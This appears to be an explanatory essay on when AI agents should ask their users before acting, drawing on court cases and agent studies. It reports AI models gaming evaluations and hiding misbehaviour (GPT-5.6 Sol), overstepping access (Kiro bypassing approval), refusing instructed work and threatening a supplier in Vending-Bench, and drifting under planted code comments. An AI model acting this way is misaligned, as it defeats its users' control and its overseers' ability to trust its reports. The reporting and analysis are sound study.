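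The agent should also check whether the clause is optional. If a customer can buy the product without it, the task doesn't require agreeing to it, so the agent can decline. If the seller lets customers opt out within 30 days, the agent can opt out and tell her. She keeps her right to a jury trial, and she and the seller can still agree to arbitrate later.

Agents could do this more reliably if sellers published their terms in a standard form that software can read. *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, from the American Arbitration Association, promotes a standard like this for deals between agents, called the Legal Context Protocol. The association provides arbitration services, so it has an interest in how agents treat arbitration clauses.

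### Taking a refund to end a dispute

Of the four deals, the refund is the only true settlement. Suppose a washing machine that cost $600 leaks, and its owner asks an AI agent to get her money back. If the shop refunds the $600 and asks for nothing except the machine, the agent has no reason to ask her before accepting, because that is what she wanted. If the shop offers $400, the agent should ask. It may have evidence that most customers in her position accept, but that doesn't show whether an extra $200 is worth another month of emails to her.

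The shop might also offer the full $600 on condition that she gives up all claims connected with the machine. If the leak ruined her kitchen floor, she would be giving up a claim that could be worth several times the refund. An agent that checks only the amount would accept the offer, and it may not know about the floor, so it needs to show her the condition as well as the sum.

She can still authorise the agent in advance, as a client can authorise a lawyer. She could tell it to accept $500 or more for the machine and to sign nothing about the floor, and it could then finish the job alone. If an engineer then reports that the leak has also damaged the flat below, her authorisation no longer covers the situation, and the agent has to ask her before it accepts anything.

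## Should an AI agent ask before it speaks for its principal?

A defence lawyer speaks for the client throughout a trial, addressing the jury, questioning witnesses and answering the judge. If the client stays silent, as Nixon did, the lawyer may even concede guilt. But only the client decides whether to testify, even if the testimony would only repeat what the lawyer has already told the jury.

AI agents also speak for people, in emails, forms and posts. Copying the rule for lawyers' speeches would let an agent write what it liked, while copying the rule for testimony would make it ask about every sentence. Neither would be much use, so the designer has to know what makes testimony different.

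### The client's own word

A defendant's testimony is evidence, unlike her lawyer's speech to the jury, which is argument. She swears to tell the truth, commits a crime if she lies, and has to answer the prosecutor's questions. If she testifies, the jury may also hear earlier statements of hers that a judge had excluded, because prosecutors can use them to contradict her. Nobody else can testify for her, because only she can say what she saw and remembers.

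In *Rock v. Arkansas*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1987, it mattered a good deal who described the shooting. Vickie Rock shot her husband during a fight in 1983, and Arkansas charged her with manslaughter. She couldn't remember the details, so her lawyer suggested hypnosis. Afterwards she recalled that her thumb had been on the hammer but her finger had not been on the trigger, and that the gun went off when her husband grabbed her arm. An expert then found that the gun was defective and could fire if hit or dropped.

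The trial judge refused to admit any memory recovered through hypnosis. Rock could testify only to what she had told the hypnotist beforehand, as recorded in brief notes. The expert told the jury about the faulty gun, but Rock could not describe how it had gone off in her hand. When she tried to describe the day, the prosecutor objected every few words. The jury convicted her, and she received ten years in prison.

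The justices voted five to four to set aside the state court's decision. Arkansas could insist on reliable evidence, but it could not exclude all such testimony without considering whether a particular defendant's memories were reliable. Justice Blackmun wrote that an accused person's right to "present his own version of events in his own words" was even more fundamental to a personal defence than the right to act as one's own lawyer.

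A defendant's right to testify is fairly recent. English and American courts once barred defendants from giving evidence because defendants had an interest in the outcome. They could make an unsworn statement, but nobody could cross-examine them on it. During the nineteenth century, nearly every American state lifted the bar. Some people worried that this would hurt defendants, since jurors might hold silence against them and even an innocent person might look bad under questioning. A defendant who can testify therefore has to decide whether to face cross-examination.

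A lawyer can give useful advice on whether a client should testify. Blackmun quoted an earlier description of the choice as "an important tactical decision as well as a matter of constitutional right". The client's authority is better explained by her giving her own word and having to answer for it than by the lawyer having nothing to contribute.

### No right to a false statement

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986) describes a limit on the client's authority over testimony. Emmanual Whiteside stabbed Calvin Love during an argument and claimed self-defence. He told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had not seen a gun but was convinced that Love had one. About a week before the trial, he said for the first time that he had seen something "metallic" in Love's hand. When Robinson asked about the change, Whiteside answered, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

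Robinson told him that this would be perjury, and that if Whiteside went ahead, Robinson would inform the judge and try to withdraw from the case. He explained that Whiteside didn't need to have seen a gun, because self-defence required only a reasonable belief that he was in danger. Whiteside testified that he "knew" Love had a gun, but admitted under cross-examination that he hadn't seen one. Robinson backed him up with evidence that people had seen Love with a sawed-off shotgun on other occasions. The jury convicted Whiteside of second-degree murder.

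All nine justices agreed that Robinson had not violated Whiteside's right to a lawyer's help. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the right to testify does not include a right to testify falsely, and that nobody has a right to a lawyer who will cooperate with perjury. Four justices would have held only that Whiteside had suffered no unfair harm. One of them, Justice Brennan, added that the majority's account of how a lawyer should respond to such a client had no legal force. An older proposal would have let the client tell the story without questions from the lawyer, who would then leave the false part out of the closing speech. The American Bar Association rejected this when it wrote the Model Rules.

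An AI agent's user has similar authority. She decides whether to make a statement, but the agent does not have to assert something false for her. Suppose a woman is claiming on her travel insurance for a stolen camera. On Monday she told the agent that she never went to the police, and on Wednesday she asks it to write that she did. The agent can do much of what Robinson did by telling her that the statement would be false and looking for a true one that would serve her equally well. Perhaps she reported the theft to the hotel, and the policy accepts a hotel's report.

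The agent should be slower than Robinson to conclude that the woman is lying. Robinson's client had given consistent statements for months and had explained why he wanted to change them. The majority in *Whiteside* noted that a federal appeals court had ruled against a different lawyer, who could give no basis for her belief that her client's alibi was false. The woman may have gone to the police on Tuesday, so the agent should ask before it refuses.

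### Arguing for someone and asserting as that person

An agent is arguing or drafting when it makes its principal's case from material that others can judge for themselves. It is making an assertion in her name when the reader will rely on her word for what she did, knows, believes or feels. An agent negotiating her rent might write that similar flats on the street cost $200 less. The landlord can check this, and if it is wrong, the agent has made a weak argument. If the agent writes that she has never missed a rent payment and that is wrong, it will look to the landlord as if she lied.

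Whether an agent writes "I" or "she" doesn't determine whether it is speaking for its principal or drafting for her. "Ms Lee has never missed a payment" relies on her word as much as "I have never missed a payment" does. A letter full of first-person claims commits her to nothing while it is a draft on her screen. An agent can write an entire witness statement without asserting anything, provided that she reads, corrects and signs it herself.

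One practical sign is whether she would have to answer questions about the statement later. A landlord who doubts her record may ask which bank she paid from. The agent has no memory of paying the rent, so it must find the answer in her records, go back to her or make something up. Language models sometimes make things up, and a made-up answer would be in her name.

### When an agent's words count against its principal

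Someone else's words can count against a principal even when everyone knows who is speaking. American courts generally exclude hearsay, but a party cannot use that rule to keep out her own statements when her opponent offers them as evidence. The Federal Rules of Evidence treat some other people's statements the same way, including those she adopted, those made by someone she authorised to speak on the subject, and certain statements by her agents and employees.

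The last group is the broadest. According to *Agent Admissions*, a chapter on the federal rule, it covers statements that employees make, while still employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs. A truck driver's remarks about his own accident qualify, but his remarks about a financial investigation of the company do not. The employer need not have authorised the remark. If the driver tells the police that he was going too fast, the injured person can use this against the company, even if the company tells its drivers to say nothing. The company may still call witnesses to contradict him.

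The rule fits AI agents badly. According to a post on an advocacy blog at Pace University, the federal rules define the maker of a statement as a person, while an AI system produces output that resembles human speech but has no memory or intent and cannot be cross-examined. A judge might therefore decide that an AI agent's email is not a statement by an "agent" under the rule.

That would probably not protect the principal. Her opponent could argue that she made the statement herself, using a program as she might use a typewriter, or that she adopted it. Both arguments are easy to make if she approved the email before the agent sent it. If she never saw it, the judge has much less evidence for either. Because her approval makes the message more clearly hers, the agent should show her the exact words, not a summary.

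A principal may also have to pay for what an agent tells other people. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, and Air Canada refused the refund.

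Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

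Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, so he did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent in law. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It requires a duty of care, which Air Canada owed because it was selling Moffatt a service. A private person whose agent gives a friend the wrong train time would not normally owe such a duty. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, for instance by relying on contract terms without producing them.

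Courts elsewhere have started to reach similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable after its website chatbot allegedly misrepresented the practice's doctors. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

Companies can also face claims based on apparent authority, which depends on what the principal's own conduct leads a reasonable outsider to believe an agent may do. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a chatbot's private instructions determine only what it was allowed to promise. A customer could rely on a promise outside those instructions if the business had led customers to believe that the chatbot could make it. The same may be true of a person who lets an agent answer from her own address for months, because people who write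 to her have good reason to think the replies are hers.

### Acting under somebody else's name

In *Moffatt*, both sides accepted that the customer had not been chatting with an employee. People who receive a message from a personal agent often have no sign that an agent sent it. An agent that works through its user's accounts can publish as her without claiming to be her, because the account already carries her name.

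Agents sometimes exceed what their users wanted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases as of June 2026 and identified twelve kinds of failure. One is the boundary violation, in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. Posting in a user's name without her permission would be a boundary violation, and so would using her identity to pass a check meant for people.

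In one of their examples, an agent acted under a person's identity, although it published nothing. In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro used elevated access inherited from an engineer to fix a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A social network is just as exposed when an agent posts from a user's account. The login is valid, so neither the network nor the user's followers can tell whether she wrote the post.

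Wang and colleagues also compare what people could do when things went wrong. A journalist who disliked what Microsoft's Bing chatbot was telling him in 2023 could close the window. A company founder whose coding agent deleted a database in 2025 learned of it only afterwards. An unwanted post is more like the database deletion, because other people may have read it before the user knows it exists, and deleting it doesn't remove the copies.

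The databases can't show how common such failures are, because they contain only publicly reported cases. The reports also rarely record whether an agent needed approval, so it is hard to know how many failures a confirmation step would have prevented. Wang and colleagues doubt that approval steps are enough, and found failures in their collection that such a step would have missed.

### Five messages

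The table applies the four-question test to five things an agent might write. In each case, the user has given only the instruction in the first column.

| Message | Turns on aims? | Costly to undo? | Beyond the task? | Already authorised? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a meeting time that is free in her calendar, when she asked it to arrange the meeting | No | No | No | Yes | Go ahead |
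| Posting an opinion on her own account, when she asked for help with a draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask |
| Apologising to a neighbour and admitting fault, when she asked it to arrange a repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask |
| Ticking a box that certifies a fact about her, when she asked it to find car insurance | No | Yes | No | Not specifically | Go ahead, which is wrong |
| Telling a colleague why she is in hospital, when she asked it to move a meeting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask, or leave it out |

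In the scheduling reply, the agent tells someone that she will be free on Tuesday, which is a statement about her. But that fact is already in her calendar, she asked for the meeting, and she can move it with a short apology. An agent that asked her about each of these replies would save her almost no time.

If a bakery owner asks an agent only to draft a post, the agent needs her approval before publishing it. If she has told it to post the opening hours every Monday, she has authorised that kind of post, and the agent can publish it without asking. That authorisation would not cover a reply to a customer who claims that the bread made him ill.

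The apology is the closest of the five to a defendant's testimony. If a branch from the user's tree has fallen on a neighbour's car, the agent could write that she is sorry about the damage, which is ordinary politeness. If it adds that she should have cut the tree back last year, the neighbour's lawyer could quote that as an admission. She may want to say it anyway, because she cares more about the friendship than about the cost of a new windscreen. Or it may be untrue, because a tree surgeon told her last year that the tree was sound. A client can forbid a lawyer to admit guilt, as McCoy did, and a user should have at least as much control over an admission that she hasn't yet considered.

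The test gives the wrong answer for the tick-box. An insurer's form might ask her to certify that she has had no accidents in five years. The answer doesn't depend on her aims, and the box is part of the task she set, so the test allows the agent to tick it. But the agent may have concluded that she had no accidents because it found no mention of one in her email. If she did have one, the insurer may refuse to pay a later claim.

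The four questions miss this because they are about what she wants, and the form is about what she knows. The law's treatment of testimony suggests that certifying a fact on the principal's word could go on the short list of acts that always need her approval, unless she has already given the agent that fact to use in such forms. The agent could then usually enter her date of birth without asking, but it would need her approval to state that she has had no accidents if it had only inferred this from her inbox. If a form requires her to sign under penalty of perjury, she should read it and sign it herself. The agent can't truthfully tick a box confirming that a human is at the keyboard, such as "I'm not a robot", even if she tells it to.

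An agent rescheduling a meeting because of its principal's hospital visit usually doesn't have to ask her whether to mention the hospital, because it can move the meeting without giving a reason. Leaving something out is a good default for private matters, since she can always tell her colleague later but can't make him forget. A defendant who stays silent, by contrast, loses her chance to speak when the trial ends. The default also fails when the other person is entitled to the information. Leaving an illness off a health insurance form that asks about illnesses is a false statement, so the agent has to ask its principal first.

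### Speaking for someone who can no longer answer

Sometimes the agent can't ask. A patient who has lost consciousness can't say whether she wants doctors to restart her heart, so someone else, usually a relative, has to speak for her. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested whether an AI agent could speak for a patient in this way.

Fifteen people in Singapore, all over 40, took part in four workshops. Each told the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which daily activities and care goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with weeks to live and a family that disagreed. For each, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons and reported whether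 they agreed. Their answers shaped the agent's next recommendation.

The participants reported agreement in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, so its recommendation matched the person's choice in only 56 cases (about 75%). In six of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended against CPR for someone who had chosen it.

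Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning influenced the participants in those nine cases. This may have helped them, since people can learn what they think by reading a good explanation. One participant said that the agent "give[s] me words that describe what I'm feeling". But the participants could accept or reject those words and an unconscious patient can't, so the 56 matches are more relevant to her case.

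Human proxies are not very accurate either. Sim and colleagues cite research in which proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One participant recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the agent was predicting choices in imagined scenarios, for people who had described their preferences to it minutes earlier.

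Participants disagreed about how much authority the agent should have. One would have preferred the agent to relatives "that want you to live no matter what". Another thought a decision about life support was too painful for a machine to make, although he had agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios. Several wanted a doctor, a relative or another person to witness the process or approve the result.

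Sim and colleagues favour a role between a decision aid and a full proxy, in which the agent represents the patient's recorded wishes to doctors and family. They leave open whether such an agent should only replay what the patient told it or should also argue for what she would want now. When the agent replays a recorded statement, the family hears the patient's own words, with their date and the reasons she gave, but when it tells them what she would say today, it is making a prediction and should tell them so.

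Such a prediction can be badly wrong. One participant, a 45-year-old widow with young children, expected CPR to do little good but chose it in most scenarios so that her children would know somebody had tried. In one scenario, the agent recommended against CPR.

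## Should an AI agent ask before it gives up or changes a goal?

An agent that stops working towards something its user asked for may leave no trace of having done so, whereas a purchase or a message usually leaves a receipt or an email that she can find. She may find out only after a deadline has passed or the flat she wanted has gone to somebody else.

Two of a criminal defendant's decisions resemble giving up a goal. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up on an acquittal, and one who lets the deadline for an appeal pass gives up on overturning the conviction. The lawyer can recommend either, but the client decides. Unlike a convicted defendant, who usually can't reopen the case, a user can normally tell an agent to start again, though how much the user loses depends on what has expired in the meantime.

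### Changing the method, dropping a part, replacing the goal

An agent that meets an obstacle may change its method, for instance by phoning a restaurant that doesn't take online bookings. It may drop part of the task, for instance by booking the table but not ordering the birthday cake. Or it may replace the goal with an easier one, for instance by booking a different restaurant and reporting that dinner is arranged.

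Lawyers can change methods fairly freely but can't replace the client's goal, as McCoy's lawyer tried to do. It is harder to say who should decide whether to drop part of the goal. Rosemond's lawyer conceded one element of the crime, that his client had paid for the shooting. The Second Circuit treated this as a choice of method, but Rosemond considered it a shameful admission. So the same concession can be a method for one client and the loss of an objective for another.

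Suppose a woman asks an agent for a hotel by the sea in the last week of June, with a room her sister's wheelchair can enter, and no hotel meets all three conditions. The agent should ask whether to relax the location or the dates. It can work out that wheelchair access has to stay, but it can't tell whether the sea is the point of the trip or a pleasant extra, or whether the sister could travel in July. A useful check for when to ask is whether the user would mind the missing part even if everything else went well.

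### The agent that closed its business

Reports of an agent that tried to shut down the business it was running come from a simulation by the company Andon Labs. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock by email, tell a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,217.93 in cash and stock, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the job.

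Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent told its helper to load goods that had not arrived yet. It also misread the rules and treated ten days without sales as failure. It then emailed a notice that it was closing the business, which it had no way to do, and when the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The system repeatedly prompted it to continue, but it refused, saying the business was dead, though it still had $476 in its account.

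The reports are accurate, but they describe one run of a 2024 model in a simulation. The agent gave up its goal against a direct instruction because it was wrong about the delivery and the rules, but it didn't choose an easier goal.

In its second-shortest run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the location and looked into permits for a new one, so it changed its method because of a wrong diagnosis. OpenAI's o3-mini typed out commands instead of issuing them for about 1,300 messages. It failed without changing its goal, because it was still trying to run the machine. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to replacing the goal. It checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent daily threats, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

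Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered from the usual mistake by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock later. If Sonnet had asked before closing the business, and kept the machine running until somebody answered, the delivery would probably have settled the question.

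Later tests are harder. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, that runs for a simulated year, and a version in which several agents compete. Newer models also stop too soon on other kinds of long task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave 17 models long command-line jobs. They passed 6.4% on average, and the best, xAI's Grok 4.5, passed 28.3%. Many runs ran out of time. When an agent chose to stop, it had often checked its work badly and wrongly concluded that it was finished. This too is failure, although to the user it looks the same as an agent dropping part of the task.

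*Push Your Agent* (2026) uses an external check to test whether agents keep working until they complete a stated quantity of work. It reports that high counts remain difficult even for stronger agents. Because the tests are controlled, they don't show how often agents fall short in ordinary work, for example by delivering 140 entries when asked for 200.

### Agents that drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. In their *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested it with a simulated investment fund. They told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails from investors and staff in favour of the other aim, but no instruction to change its goal. The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks suited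 to its original goal with the share in a run without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions told them to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal". Users rarely write such instructions, and a user who did would also be telling the agent to ignore other things she cares about.

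In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. The researchers also asked the agents at the end to state their goal. When GPT-4o mini had been given a temporary goal and then pressured to keep it, it named a wrong or mixed goal in most runs. This is fairly good evidence that the original goal had been replaced, because an agent that was merely bad at trading would still have named emissions.

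The models tended to drift more by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. A user would have trouble spotting this, since every new purchase would look right.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and nearly all of them kept to the profit goal under the same pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and several continued to pursue the wrong goal. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. In one version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited, so they pursued the goal only in part.

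Unclear instructions caused some of this. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently only when the researchers spelled out that the budget included stocks it already held. Without that detail, the agent had read an unclear request in one of two reasonable ways, rather than replacing its goal or failing at it, and one question would have cleared up the ambiguity. An agent that takes over a half-finished job should also check the original request, because the record of earlier work may reflect someone else's drift from it.

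Programming agents can drift from their instructions because of text in the files they work on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave each agent twelve programming requests and one standing rule. In one setting, the rule was to skip a repeated security check for speed, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. Across ten runs, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule at first but broke it every time by the ninth request. A second AI model read the agent's output and judged that the agent had explicitly planned the violations.

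In a different setting, GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule even without hostile comments, but the second model found no such plan. Saebo and colleagues suggest that those agents may simply have failed to follow the rule.

Breaking a user's rule that weakens security might well turn out better for her. But she may have had a reason for the rule that the agent doesn't know, and the comments that changed the agent's behaviour came from someone else. The agent can tell her it thinks the rule is unsafe, or decline the request, instead of quietly doing something different.

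### Passing the test without doing the task

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

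METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
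|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been most informative.

These are the clearest cases of goal replacement, because the model pursued a passing score instead of doing the work the score was meant to measure. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it says the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. A user therefore can't rely only on an agent to report that it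 has replaced a goal, and needs some check that the agent can't alter.

### A step that keeps the choice open

A lawyer who doubts that an appeal is worthwhile can file a short notice that preserves the right to bring one. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished filing this notice from pursuing the appeal itself in *Garza v. Idaho* (2019), which FindLaw reprints. Gilberto Garza had signed two plea agreements in which he gave up his right to appeal, and he received ten years in prison. Shortly after sentencing he told his lawyer that he wanted to appeal, and by his own account he kept reminding the lawyer by phone and letter. The lawyer replied that an appeal was "problematic" because of the agreements, and filed nothing before the deadline.

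In Idaho, a defendant has 42 days to appeal. A federal court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes how the Idaho Supreme Court dismissed a prisoner's appeals because he had filed them after 90 days.

Garza won by six votes to three, and the justices gave him a new chance to appeal without making him show that he had a good argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, repeated an earlier description of filing the notice of appeal as "a purely ministerial task". In federal courts the notice only has to identify who is appealing, against which judgment and to which court. A lawyer who later finds nothing worth arguing can tell the judges so and ask to withdraw. Even an agreement not to appeal leaves some arguments open, such as the claim that the defendant didn't understand the agreement.

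Justice Thomas thought that filing a notice of appeal would have been "worse than pointless". Garza wanted to serve his sentences at the same time, which his plea agreements ruled out, and challenging the agreements could have freed Idaho to bring more charges and seek a life sentence. The majority answered that filing a notice does not necessarily break a plea agreement, since the defendant might then raise only arguments he had not waived.

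The disagreement is partly about numbers. Let p be the chance that the principal still wants the goal, V the value to her of keeping it open if she does, and c the cost of the step that keeps it open. The step is worth taking when

pV > c.

Garza asked repeatedly, so p was close to 1. The majority thought c was small and V impossible to judge so early, while Thomas thought V was zero and c might be life in prison. Suppose an agent looking for a flat can hold one for $20 while it waits for the user's answer. If there is a 30% chance that she wants the flat, and having the choice would then be worth $400 to her, the hold is worth $120 on average. The agent should pay for it if her instructions allow the expense.

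The Cato Institute (2018), a think tank, argued in its brief in the case that the rule from *McCoy* applies equally to the decision whether to appeal. The majority relied on a narrower ground, the lawyer's failure to carry out a clear instruction.

An agent waiting for an answer can apply the same idea. It should save its work so that she or another agent could pick it up, take any easy step that keeps the option from expiring, and carry on with the parts that don't depend on her answer. It should report to her what has gone wrong, what it has done to keep the goal achievable, when that protection ends and what will happen if she doesn't reply.

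### When the principal never answers

Garza had told his lawyer what he wanted, while Nixon never told his. The majority in *Garza* left in place the separate rules for clients whose wishes are less clear. A user who gave an instruction at the start and then stopped replying falls between the two cases. Her instruction is still the best evidence of what she wants, and her silence doesn't permit the agent to drop the goal or commit her to a new one.

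Suppose a user has asked an agent to submit a job application by midnight on Friday, using facts and documents she has supplied. The agent asks which of two referees she prefers and gets no reply. If it sends nothing, she misses the deadline. If it names the referee she used last time, she can probably write to the employer on Monday to change the name. The agent should submit the application with that referee. When it asked, it should have told her which referee it would name if she didn't reply.

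This works only while the fallback stays within her original request. If the form also required her to resign from her present job, the agent should let the deadline pass. An agent also can't pay for holds indefinitely, so it needs a limit from the outset, such as a total sum or a final date. When it reaches that limit, it should stop and leave a record of where things stand.

An agent that keeps waiting can also end up abandoning its goal. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from the vending-machine test, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, because it got stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day.

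### Carrying on for too long

The opposite mistake is to press on when a goal is no longer worth pursuing. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a version of this, which it calls over-persistence. On one task, a model trained on shorter stretches of work succeeded in five of eight attempts, while a model trained on stretches twice as long succeeded in three of eight and took nearly twice as many steps. On another task, the second model often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and then broke the program while trying to fix it. Eight attempts are too few to say much about the size of the effect.

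Agents can also miss a change of goal. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to ask for lower emissions, without sending a message about the change. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while OpenAI's and Google's models switched at once. A user who edits a task description in a shared document may assume that the agent will notice.

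Pausing work on a goal and giving it up carry different risks. Suppose an agent is negotiating a lower rent for a woman and finds, in the inbox it is using, that she has given her landlord notice. It should pause the negotiation, which it can do without asking her because it can resume tomorrow. But it should ask before telling the landlord that she no longer wants the lower rent, because she may have given notice as a bargaining move and the landlord may not repeat the offer.

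### One coding task

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to let customers pay and receive refunds in euros as well as dollars, and wants all the automated tests to pass by Monday. By Sunday only one test still fails, because a euro refund comes out one cent too low. The table applies the four questions to what the agent might do next.

| Action | Turns on aims? | Costly to undo? | Beyond the task? | Already authorised? | Result |
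|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different free piece of code to convert the currencies | No | No | No | Yes, by implication | Go ahead |
| Finish the rest in a separate copy of the code and tell her that refunds are missing | Yes | No | No | No | Go ahead |
| Open euro payments to customers without refunds | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Ask |
| Change the test so that it accepts the wrong amount | Usually no | Yes, if she doesn't notice | Yes | No | Ask |

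The test has a weakness when an agent leaves out part of the task, as with the refunds. The question about scope covers only acts that go beyond the task, so the omission can be caught only by asking about aims and how hard the act is to undo. How hard it is to undo depends on whether she knows. If the agent tells her on Sunday, she can postpone the launch, but otherwise she may hear about it from a customer who wants his money back. The agent should therefore treat any omission it hasn't reported as hard to undo.

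Changing the test removes the evidence that would have shown the user the fault. The agent may be right that the test is wrong, perhaps because the test's author assumed a different rounding rule. In that case, it can show the user both amounts and let her choose.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes how, over hundreds of edits, a programming agent's goal can drift from meeting the original specification to passing the immediate test. It proposes reminding the agent of its goal every 20 to 50 steps. If the number of unmet requirements stops falling over several checks, the agent should reformulate the goal or ask a person. In the shop, reformulating the goal would mean deciding that refunds don't matter, so the agent should ask the owner.

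While the agent waits for her answer, it can leave the live shop alone, save the new code separately and keep the failing test visible. Its message should list the fixes it has tried and ask whether she would rather launch without refunds or wait. If she hasn't answered by Monday, the shop keeps selling in dollars. She will have missed her deadline, but she can launch euro payments with or without refunds whenever she replies.
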